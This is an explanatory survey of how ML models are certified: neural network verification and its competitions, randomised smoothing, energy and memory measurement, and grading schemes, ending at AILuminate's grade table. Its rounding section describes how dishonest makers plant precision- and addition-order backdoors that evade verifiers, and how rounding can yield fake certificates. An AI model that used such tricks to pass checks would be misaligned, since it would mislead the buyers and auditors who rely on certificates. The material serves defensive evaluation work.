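A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each of the two units can output anything from 0 to 1, so the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that the label is safe. But the two units can never both output 1, because $x$ and $-x$ cannot both be positive. If the verifier splits the problem at zero, one of the units outputs zero in each half, so the margin is at least 0.5 in both halves and the label is safe over the whole range.

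This method of splitting is called *branch and bound*. It makes verification slow because each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, and a large network has millions of units. Better verifiers calculate tighter ranges, so they need fewer splits, and they check many cases at once on a graphics processor.

An annual competition is the best guide to what verifiers can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools that tackled 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which averages about two and a half minutes. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

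The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The share solved depends heavily on who picks the problems, however. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then attempts one proof without splitting, settled 46 percent, but the proposers of some benchmarks had removed the pictures that simple methods could handle.

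The networks are small by current standards. Most of the image classifiers have at most a few million weights, and the two vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind chatbots, have only about 70,000 each. One benchmark uses a network with 138 million weights, but that benchmark has only 18 problems, with about 20 minutes for each, and some of the problems allow only one pixel to change.

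Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect, including one from the winner. Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. A false proof is harder to notice, because nobody knows the right answer to most problems and the organizers find out only when another tool produces a counterexample. Two benchmarks deal with this by using problems with known answers. One consists of 100 logic puzzles turned into networks, half with a solution and half without. Every problem in the other has a hidden counterexample that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so any "proof" probably comes from a bug.

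One new benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The networks had been trained to be easier to verify. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proved that no change of up to ε alters the label. Adding the images the verifier did not finish gives an upper bound on the true figure.

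| Data and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified plus unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 32.4% |

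For the standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the verifier determined the true robustness to within 1.3 percentage points, which no attack could do. For the wide network at 2/255, it left 1,433 images unfinished, and these alone took more than 16 days of computing time. The wide network is slightly more accurate than the standard one on ordinary images, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. It may be less robust or only harder to verify.

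At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is about 35 percent, while the top network on RobustBench has an accuracy of about 74 percent under attack. These are different networks, so the gap doesn't measure how much AutoAttack misses. Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate, and nobody can yet verify the huge network at the top of the leaderboard. A buyer may have to choose between a network with modest proven accuracy and one with much higher measured accuracy that a better attack could lower.

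### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* works for networks of any size because it never looks inside them. It replaces the classifier with a vote over many noisy copies of the picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in 2019:

1. Add random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to the picture, and record the classifier's label.
2. Repeat this thousands of times and find the most common label.
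3. Compute a lower confidence bound $p$ on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.
4. If $p$ is above one half, no change to the picture shorter than $R$ can alter the winner of the vote, where

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point with a fraction $p$ of the area under a standard bell curve to its left.

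The certificate is a worst-case claim, but the sampling only has to estimate an average, the share of noisy copies that receive a certain label. A theorem then limits how much that share can change if an attacker shifts the picture slightly, because the distribution of noisy copies around the new picture overlaps heavily with the old one. Differential privacy uses noise in a similar way.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 10,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". With 99.9 percent confidence, $p$ is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6. If only 9,000 of the copies get the label, the radius shrinks to about 0.6. If 100,000 copies were run and all agreed, the radius would still be only 1.9. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, a change of length 1.6 can shift every value by about one 8-bit step or turn two values from darkest to brightest, but it can't turn a whole pixel, which has three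 values, from black to white.

The certificate covers the vote, not the original classifier, so a buyer who runs the network only once per picture to save time has no guarantee. A larger σ allows larger radii but usually lowers accuracy, because noise makes pictures harder to recognize. Each certificate can be wrong with a probability of up to one in a thousand, so among 10,000 certified pictures about ten may have a radius that is too large.

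### When rounding breaks a proof

These proofs are about exact numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) gives $2^{24}$ again. Subtracting $2^{24}$ then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used such errors to find harmful changes inside regions that a program had certified as safe. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds a constant $b$ and picks the label from the sign of the total. Its exact certified radius is the distance to the border between the two labels:

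$$R=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

If the computer rounds the computed radius upwards, a thin shell of the certified region lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by that radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers. It succeeded on more than half of the inputs for random linear classifiers, on up to 23 percent for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and on up to 15 percent for a neural network certified with an earlier version of α,β-CROWN. All of these rates should be zero. They were calculated using ordinary arithmetic to measure the size of the change, which can also round in the attacker's favour. When Jin and colleagues removed that advantage, the rates fell but stayed above zero.

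For an honest maker, the damage is usually small, because the harmful changes lie at the very edge of the certified region and slightly larger ones would have been outside the guarantee anyway. But rounding errors grow with the number of inputs and operations, and the ones Jin and colleagues exploited ranged from $10^{-13}$ to 1,000. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is therefore unreliable, and they could still attack some radii after subtracting 0.1. Their repair is to use interval arithmetic, in which the program calculates a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result, always rounds them outwards, and certifies only the lower limit of the radius.

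Randomised smoothing also has rounding problems. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) warns that a dishonest company could exploit them to produce fake certificates for a test set known in advance. The paper also offers a corrected procedure that adds almost no overhead for images, so there is little reason to leave it out of a suite.

A dishonest maker can do far more damage by exploiting differences between the machine that runs the verifier and the one that runs the product. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) adds a unit to a digit classifier that calculates $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit, and the altered network gives wrong labels when it is 0. The network's accuracy was 98.11 percent in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. A verifier that uses 64-bit arithmetic therefore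 checks only the network's accurate behavior.

Other backdoors responded to the order in which the computer adds numbers, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of pictures submitted at once. One network running in PyTorch on a graphics processor was 98.11 percent accurate when it received ten pictures at a time and 0.11 percent accurate when it received them one by one.

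Szász and colleagues tried these networks on ten verifier set-ups, including several versions of the α,β-CROWN family.

| Backdoor | Set-ups that caught it |
|---|---|
| Different precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 10 |

The hardest backdoor never switched on in any of the eight environments tested, so missing it is a smaller failing than missing the one for precision. The verifiers may have been right about the network as a mathematical object, which is what their developers set out to verify, but buyers run code on a machine. An honest maker is very unlikely to create such a backdoor by accident, but a maker who wants a certificate has a motive to plant one and the access to do it.

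Rounding also affects tools built in good faith. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that some counterexamples worked on one machine but failed on another. With a tolerance of one millionth, more counterexamples counted as valid and more "proofs" as wrong. The number of incorrect answers from SobolBox, which claims a property holds when its search finds no violation, rose from 55 to 437, and two other tools swapped places in the ranking.

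With a tolerance, one tool may correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the altered input to lie within the allowed region, with no tolerance, and reran it with a fixed version of the software. If the output then misses the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot be used to penalize a tool that claimed a proof. This makes the results reproducible, although a different machine could still give a different answer in borderline cases.

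Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that covers every machine, and they suspect that finding the worst order of addition is computationally intractable in general. The problem is much easier if the maker fixes the order, precision and rounding rules in advance. A verifier that calculates its ranges in exactly the same way then gives bounds that hold for the running code. The maker can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which represents every value as a whole number of small, equal steps and makes rounding errors easier to bound. In either case, the certificate applies only to the set-up the verifier modelled, so it should list the precision, software version, hardware and number of inputs processed at once.

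## How accurately can energy, time and memory be measured?

Two careful testers can report quite different energy figures for the same run of a program, depending on which parts of the computer they count and whether they measure the power or assume a value. Energy, time and memory still look easier to test than robustness, because a tester only has to run the program and take readings.

Power, in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A computer that draws 300 watts for ten seconds uses 3,000 watt-seconds, and 3.6 million watt-seconds make one kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill. There are three common ways to get an energy figure:

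- Multiply the running time by a fixed wattage, usually the processor's *thermal design power*, which is the heat its cooling system has to cope with. The ML Emissions Calculator, a web form, works this way.
- Run software that reads the power sensors built into the processors at short intervals and adds up the results. CodeCarbon is a popular tool of this kind.
- Plug the computer into a meter at the wall socket, which records everything the machine draws, including its fans and the energy its power supply loses as heat.

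### Checking the estimates against a meter

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, used all three methods at once on a workstation with an Intel i9-13900K processor and an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card. The plug-in meter was cheap, so Fischer pointed a camera at its display and wrote software to read the digits. The test covered 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, with 2 million to 23 billion parameters. Each classifier labelled ImageNet pictures for two minutes, and each language model answered prompts for 15 minutes. Fischer averaged three runs.

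The fixed estimate, which assumed 300 watts, was up to 40 percent too high for small models and up to 40 percent too low for large ones, one of which drew 534 watts. CodeCarbon's figures rose and fell with the meter's but were consistently 20 to 30 percent too low.

The range from −40 to +40 percent depends on the wattage the tester assumes. Fischer took 300 watts from the ML Emissions Calculator, but NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts. Using 450 watts would have made every estimate 50 percent higher, and the errors would have ranged from about −10 to +110 percent.

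CodeCarbon's error is easier to correct because the software always underestimates energy use. It leaves out power supply losses, cooling and peripheral devices. If its figure is 20 to 30 percent too low, dividing it by 0.75 brings it within about 7 percent of the true value. But that factor comes from one workstation, as Fischer acknowledges, and finding the factor for another machine requires a meter.

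Fischer also ran the classifiers on the CPU alone. For nearly all of them, the error per 1,000 pictures was more than ten times as large as with the graphics card. In the most extreme case, CodeCarbon's error grew from 12 watt-seconds to 5,225. These are absolute errors, and a CPU needs much more energy per picture, so the same percentage error produces a larger number. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the tools are ten times less accurate on a CPU. CodeCarbon's percentage error can't generally be ten times as large there, because an estimate that is already 20 to 30 percent too low can't become 200 percent too low.

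Energy use also depends on settings. Classifying 16 pictures at a time took less energy per picture than classifying four at a time. For language models, Fischer compared two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Answers at 0.1 used more energy than answers at 0.7, and the amounts varied more between models. Temperature does not change how much arithmetic each word takes, so the most likely explanation is that some models wrote longer answers at 0.1. Energy per answer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the answers were.

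The meter also has errors, and Fischer does not give its accuracy or the smallest step on its display. A two-minute run at 300 watts uses only 0.01 kilowatt-hours, so if the display counted in steps of 0.001 kilowatt-hours, rounding could put a single run off by up to 10 percent. That might hide differences between individual classifiers, but it would not explain why CodeCarbon's estimates are too low for every model.

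### Default values

Energy estimates can depend heavily on the tool used. Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023), in *How to Estimate Carbon Footprint When Training Deep Learning Models?*, tried seven tools on five computing set-ups in France, some of which had wattmeters. They trained a small digit classifier for about a minute and a network that removes noise from photographs for about two hours. The tools disagreed widely, partly because some counted the whole machine and others only the program under test. They also differed in how they treated *idle power*, which a computer draws when it has nothing to do.

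When a tool cannot read the sensors or identify the chip, it may substitute a default value. These were the defaults for the CPU in 2023:

| Tool | What it used for an unidentified CPU without sensor readings |
|---|---|
| Green Algorithms | 12 watts per core, at full load unless the user enters another |
| CodeCarbon | 85 watts, at an assumed 50 percent load |
| Eco2AI | 100 watts, scaled by the program's measured load |
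| Cumulator | 250 watts, a figure for a graphics card |
| CarbonTracker | Nothing: it left the CPU out |

For an unidentified chip with 16 cores, Green Algorithms would assume 192 watts and CodeCarbon 42.5 watts. These values may have changed, but *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) still describes CodeCarbon's assumption of 50 percent. A CodeCarbon figure may therefore come from sensors or from a default, and a certificate should state which.

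Another problem is that short runs yield few readings. In 2023, CodeCarbon took a reading every 15 seconds by default, so it would have sampled the one-minute experiment only about four times.

### When errors cancel

Many labels score a model relative to another model, and some measuring errors then disappear. If the true energies of models A and B are $E_A$ and $E_B$, and the tool's relative errors are $e_A$ and $e_B$, the reported ratio is

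$$\frac{(1+e_A)\,E_A}{(1+e_B)\,E_B}$$

The two errors cancel when they are equal. The table applies four kinds of error to a small model that actually uses 100 watt-seconds per task and a large one that uses 200.

| Error | Small model | Large model | Reported ratio (true ratio: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 25 percent too low | 75 | 150 | 2.00 |
| Small 20 percent too low, large 30 percent too low | 80 | 140 | 1.75 |
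| Small 40 percent too high, large 40 percent too low | 140 | 120 | 0.86 |
| 20 watt-seconds missing from each | 80 | 180 | 2.25 |

Sensor-based figures are usually accurate enough to rank two models whose energy use differs by a factor of two, provided that the tester uses the same tool and machine for both. Estimates that assume a fixed wattage are much worse, because they can reverse the order. They assign the same power to every model on a given machine, so estimated energy is proportional to running time, and an energy grade based on it repeats the grade for speed.

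Measurement errors don't cancel if the two models are measured by different methods. A developer who compares a CodeCarbon figure for their own model with a metered figure for a rival's gives their own model an advantage of 20 to 30 percent. Errors also don't cancel if the claim is an absolute limit, such as less than one watt-second per picture.

### Counting operations instead of measuring

Instead of measuring, a tester can count the arithmetic operations in a network. The count is the same on every machine, and Morik and colleagues used it as the runtime entry in the upper half of their care labels for image classifiers. Their own measurements show that it can be a very poor guide to actual runtime. MobileNetV3 needs 0.45 billion operations per picture and ResNet-18 needs 3.64 billion, about eight times as many, but on the CPU MobileNetV3 took only 11 percent less time (28.01 milliseconds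 against 31.41). AlexNet needs three times as many operations as MobileNetV3 but finished in 10.52 milliseconds, well under half the time.

Dividing the measured CPU energy by the number of operations shows where the count fails.

| Classifier | Operations per picture (billions) | CPU energy per picture (watt-seconds) | Energy per billion operations (watt-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.43 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
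| ResNet-18 | 3.64 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| VGG11 | 15.23 | 5.99 | 0.39 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 2.67 |

For AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG11, the operation count predicts energy use quite well. MobileNetV3 uses more than six times as much energy as the figures for those three networks would suggest. Its designers reduced the arithmetic by splitting each layer into smaller steps, and a processor doing many small steps spends more time moving data. Morik and colleagues suspect the cause was running the plain PyTorch version without adjusting it for the hardware. If so, better software could narrow the gap, which is another reason to test the version the buyer will run.

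The paper also says that MobileNetV3 "consumes more energy and memory" than ResNet-18. This is right for memory, but the paper's inference measurements show the opposite for energy. MobileNetV3 used 1.20 watt-seconds per image on the CPU and 0.17 with the graphics card, while ResNet-18 used 1.50 and 0.21.

The remark would be true of training, which took 35.13 kilowatt-hours for MobileNetV3 and 6.55 for ResNet-18. MobileNetV3 used about 20 percent less energy per pass through the data but needed 600 passes instead of 90. It saves 0.30 watt-seconds per picture on the CPU, so it would have to classify about 340 million pictures to make up for the extra training energy. Morik and colleagues extrapolated the training figures from ten measured passes. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues found that measuring part of a training run seems to work, but any error in the measured part carries over to the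 estimate for the whole run.

The number of parameters is just as poor a guide to memory. MobileNetV3 has 5.48 million parameters, which take up about 22 megabytes at four bytes each, while ResNet-18's take up 47 megabytes and AlexNet's 244 megabytes. Yet peak memory on the CPU was 0.83 gigabytes for MobileNetV3 and 0.65 gigabytes for each of the others. Most of that memory must therefore have held other things, such as the PyTorch library and the network's intermediate results. A buyer checking whether a model will fit on a small device needs its peak memory, measured with the software and batch size they plan to use.

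### What MLPerf Power fixes

MLPerf is a family of speed tests run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes how it measures energy on machines from tiny sensors to data centres. The main principle is to measure the whole system. A graphics card may be idle while the CPU loads data, so a figure for one chip can miss much of the work.

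For most servers that answer requests, a separate computer starts the test and records readings from an approved power analyzer. A trial run finds the highest current and voltage, and the analyzer is then set to that range for greater precision. If the task takes less than 60 seconds, the machine repeats it until a minute has passed.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference v2.0* (2022) requires power and speed to come from the same run, so a company cannot run a test three times and combine the highest speed with the lowest power. This rule matters because, as Tschand and colleagues report, giving up less than 1 percent of speed improved energy efficiency by up to 28 percent in some submissions. Companies must also publish their power-management settings, and a result that nobody can replicate is invalid. For tiny devices, EEMBC, which writes benchmarks for embedded chips, requires a typical chip,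 because a maker could otherwise pick one that uses unusually little power.

These rules make results comparable, but the figures leave out some of the energy that a buyer will pay for. They cover only the time when the model is working, which excludes loading and preparing data. They include the fans inside a server but not cooling supplied by the building. A model that starts afresh for each request, or that runs in a hot data centre, will use more energy than its MLPerf figure.

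Large training systems are too big to measure with separate analyzers, so companies use the monitoring equipment already in their machines and may estimate the power used by the network switches. Only 12 of the 1,841 results that Tschand and colleagues analyzed were for training. The energy needed to train a model has no single value because it depends on the size of the system. In submissions for one language model, using 64 times as many chips cut training time by 93 percent but raised energy use 3.8-fold.

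Independent testers can also have trouble getting the measuring tools. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) objects that the instruments are expensive and that the method ignores features specific to language models. Under the 2022 rules, only MLCommons members could get the measuring software. Built-in sensors are cheaper, but NVIDIA's *GPU Telemetry with AI Perf* warns against comparing readings from NVIDIA and AMD chips without checking that they mean the same thing.

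### A tenfold gain in efficiency

An efficiency figure from an MLPerf test is not necessarily based on metered power. MLPerf Endpoints, a newer test, measures how fast a system serves language models to many users at once. In November 2026, Koparkar (2026) announced in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin system delivered more than ten times the "throughput per watt" of its predecessor, the GB300, at the same response speed. The result was provisional, pending verification by MLCommons.

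| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Requests handled at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second, per user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| 90 percent of first tokens arrived within | 2.3 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Power used in the comparison | 60 kW | 100.89 kW |

Dividing tokens per second by power gives 37 tokens per second per kilowatt for the GB300 and 410 for Vera Rubin, a ratio of 11. But NVIDIA (2026) explains in a technical post that the comparison uses "provisioned power", the capacity set aside for a system, which may be more than the system draws. The GB300 was handling one request per chip and Vera Rubin 32, so the GB300 may well have drawn a smaller share of its provisioned power. If it drew 60 percent and Vera Rubin 90 percent, the ratio in metered energy would be about 7. Either ratio would be a large improvement.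 Provisioned power is useful for planning a data centre, but it does not measure energy use, and SemiAnalysis warns in *Energy per token* that figures based on provisioned power and on chip sensors are "not interchangeable".

"The same response speed" also needs a definition. Both systems delivered at least 50 tokens per second to each user, but Vera Rubin's users could wait about twice as long for an answer to begin. Speed per user depends on the formula used. Dividing Vera Rubin's total output by its 1,024 simultaneous requests gives 40 tokens per second, not 50.4. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, notes that benchmarks use terms such as "latency" and "tokens per second" inconsistently. It proposes definitions but no test procedure.

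### Models behind an online service

Many of the most capable language models are available only over the internet. A tester can time the answers, but the measured time includes network delays and any wait in a queue, and it may change when the service gets busier. The tester cannot measure memory or energy use without the provider's help.

The usual substitute is a calculation. EcoLogits, for example, estimates energy from a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it generates. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared these estimates with CodeCarbon measurements in 31 runs of four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The median ratio of measured to estimated energy was 0.9, and *MÖVE* concludes that EcoLogits has no systematic bias. However, if CodeCarbon's readings were 25 percent too low, as they were on Fischer's workstation, the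 true median ratio would be about 1.2.

An error of that size would be tolerable for a rough estimate, but the check used models whose parameter counts are public. For many commercial services, both the parameter count and the hardware are guesses. The energy per answer also depends on how many other customers are sharing the machine at that moment. A provider could meter its servers and publish their total energy use with the number of requests, but it would still need a rule for dividing the energy between long and short answers. Without such data, a certification suite can report an online model's response times, but it should label any energy figure an estimate.

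## How do measurements become grades?

A figure such as 1.20 watt-seconds per picture means little to a buyer who does not know how much energy other classifiers use. A letter grade supplies that comparison, but it depends on both the measurement and the grading rule. Existing rules use expert votes, rankings, ratios to a reference model or fixed thresholds.

### Expert votes

The upper half of a care label for Markov random fields shows experts' ratings of the theory. For the 2022 labels, a majority vote of ten experts decided each rating, and Morik and colleagues settled ties in the method's favour. The experts used a written scale, on which a method earns an A in a category if it meets all or most of the applicable criteria, a B if it meets the majority, a C if it meets fewer than half and a D if it meets very few or none.

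"Most" and "the majority" overlap, so a method that meets seven criteria out of ten could get an A or a B. Experts may also lower a grade for significant drawbacks. This is sensible because some criteria matter more than others, but it means nobody can recompute the grade from the list of criteria.

Voting can also hide disagreement. If five experts vote for A and five for D, the tie rule produces an A. If four vote for A, three for B and three for C, A wins although six of the ten experts voted for a lower grade. The median vote would be B, which seems a fairer summary. Printing the vote counts beside the letter would show the disagreement in both cases.

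Votes make the most sense for properties that no instrument can measure, such as how hard a method is to set up. The experts gave the junction tree algorithm an A for usability because it has no settings to tune. They gave belief propagation a C because its stopping rule is hard to set, since more rounds do not always help.

### Ranking against other models

In the 2021 paper, Morik and colleagues graded the image classifiers by dividing the results for each property into quarters, with an A for the best quarter, a B for the next and so on. They tested only four classifiers, so each property has exactly one A, one B, one C and one D. They printed labels for MobileNetV3 and ResNet-18, and the rule also determines the letters for the other two.

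| Classifier | Accuracy | Operations | Parameters | Training energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | A | A | A | D |
| ResNet-18 | B | C | B | B |
| VGG11 | C | D | D | C |
| AlexNet | D | B | C | A |

These letters only rank the four classifiers, so the lowest-ranked one gets a D even if all four are excellent. ResNet-18 gets a B for an accuracy of 69.76 percent and VGG11 gets a C for 69.02 percent, a difference of 370 pictures in 50,000. One letter also separates MobileNetV3 from ResNet-18, which it beats by more than four percentage points, and VGG11 from AlexNet, which it beats by more than twelve.

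The grades also change when a tester adds models to the comparison. If the tester adds four classifiers that are all more accurate than MobileNetV3, or four that are all less accurate than AlexNet, each letter then goes to two classifiers.

| Classifier | Original four | Four better ones added | Four worse ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | A | C | A |
| ResNet-18 | B | C | A |
| VGG11 | C | D | B |
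| AlexNet | D | D | B |

ResNet-18 can get an A, a B or a C for the same accuracy depending on which models it is compared with, so whoever chooses those models determines the grades. Morik and colleagues acknowledge that testing more models would refine their ratings. A large set chosen by someone with no stake in the outcome would help a lot. Even then, a ranking is useful mainly to a buyer who has to choose one of the models in the set, since it doesn't show whether any of them is good enough.

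### Ratios to a reference model

A ratio preserves the size of a lead. Fischer, Jakobs and Morik (2023), in *Energy Efficiency Considerations for Popular AI Benchmarks*, graded simple classifiers on ten data sets by comparing each one with a *reference model*. If $\mu_i(X)$ is the result of model $X$ on property $i$ and $X^*$ is the reference model, the *index* is

$$\iota_i(X)=\left(\frac{\mu_i(X)}{\mu_i(X^*)}\right)^{\sigma_i}$$

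The exponent $\sigma_i$ is 1 for properties where more is better, such as accuracy, and −1 where less is better, such as energy, so a higher index is always better. The reference model scores 1, and a model that uses half as much energy scores 2 for energy. The tester then sorts the indexes into five bins, from A to E. Fischer and colleagues chose references that were "as mediocre as possible", to leave room above and below.

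With ResNet-18 as the reference, the four ImageNet classifiers have these indexes:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Operations | Parameters | Training energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 1.06 | 8.09 | 2.13 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VGG11 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| AlexNet | 0.81 | 2.55 | 0.19 | 2.65 |

VGG11 and ResNet-18 now score almost the same on accuracy, as they should. Replacing the reference would change all of these numbers, but adding a fifth classifier would not affect them.

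The table also shows a problem with using the same bins for every property, as Fischer and colleagues did. Accuracy varies far less than the other properties. Among the most efficient methods in their experiments, the index for classification quality ranged from 0.87 to 1.75, while the index for the number of parameters ranged from almost zero to 950. If an A required an index of at least 1.5, no classifier could earn one for accuracy relative to ResNet-18, because perfect accuracy gives an index of only 1.43.

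Using the error rate instead of accuracy would help. Against a reference that is 98 percent accurate, a model with 99 percent accuracy has an index of 1.01, but it makes half as many errors, so its index for errors is 2. Both figures are correct, and the choice between them could change the model's grade by two letters. Separate grade bins for each property would also help.

According to Fischer's 2025 dissertation, STREP, the group's public successor to the care label suite, changed the reference for each property to the best model in the database. An index of 0.8 therefore means 80 percent of the best known result. By default, STREP then divides the models into five equal groups by index and gives the top group an A, but users can move the boundaries.

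Converting measurements into indexes does not change their order, so STREP would give the same letter for a single property if it ranked the raw measurements. The letter omits the sizes of the gaps, which the index preserves.

### Fixed thresholds

With fixed thresholds, a model's grade does not depend on other models. If a classifier needs at least 75 percent accuracy for an A, 65 percent for a B and 55 percent for a C, then MobileNetV3, ResNet-18 and VGG11 all get a B and AlexNet gets a C. The 2022 care labels grade running time, memory and energy this way, with badge colours that depend on the order of magnitude of the measurement.

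A buyer with a definite requirement, such as an answer within 50 milliseconds, needs a threshold. But someone has to choose the threshold, and thresholds go out of date. One that suits a particular use may also be wrong for another. An accuracy of 75 percent might be fine for sorting holiday photographs but far too low for reading X-rays.

### Combining several grades

Each component of a Markov random field has its own ratings, and the care label normally shows the worst of them. For example, training by gradient descent gets an A for reliability but belief propagation gets a D, so their combination gets a D.

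| Configuration | Expressivity | Usability | Reliability | Running time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With junction tree | A | B | A | D | D |
| With belief propagation | A | C | D | B | B |

The worst-component rule is right for reliability, because correct training does not make up for wrong probabilities. It also suits running time, since the slowest component usually accounts for most of the total. It is less convincing for usability, because one awkward setting is surely better than three.

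The 2023 energy labels go further and combine the grades for different properties into one overall grade, using a *weighted median*. The tester sorts the grades from best to worst and adds up their weights in that order until the sum reaches half the total. The grade at that point is the overall grade. With equal weights, a model graded A, A, A and E gets an A overall.

The next table compares this with the worst grade and with an average that counts an A as 5 points and an E as 1.

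| Grades on four properties | Worst | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, E | E | A | B |
| B, B, B, B | B | B | B |
| A, E, E, E | E | E | D |

If the overall grade is the worst of a model's individual grades, a reader cannot distinguish a model with one serious flaw from a model with three. If it is the average, a model with a serious flaw looks the same as one that is good all round, and if it is the median, the flawed model looks better.

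Fischer and colleagues divided eight properties into three groups (complexity, quality and resources) and gave each group a third of the weight in the overall grade. A small, fast model with an A on every measure of complexity and resources therefore gets an A overall, even if it has an E on every measure of quality.

Something close to this happened in their results on a data set of face photographs, where the task is to decide whether two pictures show the same person. The most efficient method got an overall A, but its F1 score, a measure of classification quality, was 52.9 percent. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the method is of little use for recognizing faces. Its quality index was still a respectable 0.91 because the reference model scored only about 58 percent.

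*GAISSALabel*, a web tool that Duran, Castaño and colleagues built in 2024, gives a label from A to E based on a weighted average of indexes for properties such as emissions, running time and accuracy. Oddly, the training label counts downloads as a sign of efficiency, so a popular model can look greener than an unpopular one that used the same energy. If a figure is missing, the label leaves it out and shows a question mark, so a developer may get a better grade by not reporting a bad result. The person in charge of the tool can also change the properties, weights and scale, so two GAISSALabel grades may follow different rules.

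STREP now uses a weighted sum of indexes. Using the best model as the reference has an awkward consequence. Suppose two classifiers, P and Q, are compared with accuracy and energy equally important, and then a third, R, is added that is very inaccurate but uses almost no energy.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Energy per task | Score without R | Score with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 10 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
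| Q | 64% | 5 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| R | 40% | 0.1 | | 0.75 |

Without R, Q ranks ahead of P because it uses the least energy. When R is included, it becomes the standard for energy, and P and Q both score close to zero on it. Accuracy then decides between them, and P moves ahead. A buyer who would never consider R therefore gets different advice, even though neither P nor Q has changed. Scoring against a fixed reference model would avoid this reversal.

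An average or weighted sum suits buyers who would accept a loss on one property in exchange for a gain on another. But few buyers would accept a classifier that guesses, however much energy it saves. For those who would not, it is better to set a minimum for each essential property and combine scores only for the models that pass. STREP can also compute separate scores for quality and resources, which at least leaves the trade-off visible.

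### How AILuminate grades chatbots

AILuminate, a family of safety benchmarks from MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, bases its grades on ratios and one fixed threshold. The official safety test gives a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts per language, covering twelve kinds of hazard. A group of other language models judges which responses violate the benchmark's rules, and the grade depends on the number of violations.

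| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1 percent of all responses |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference system |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

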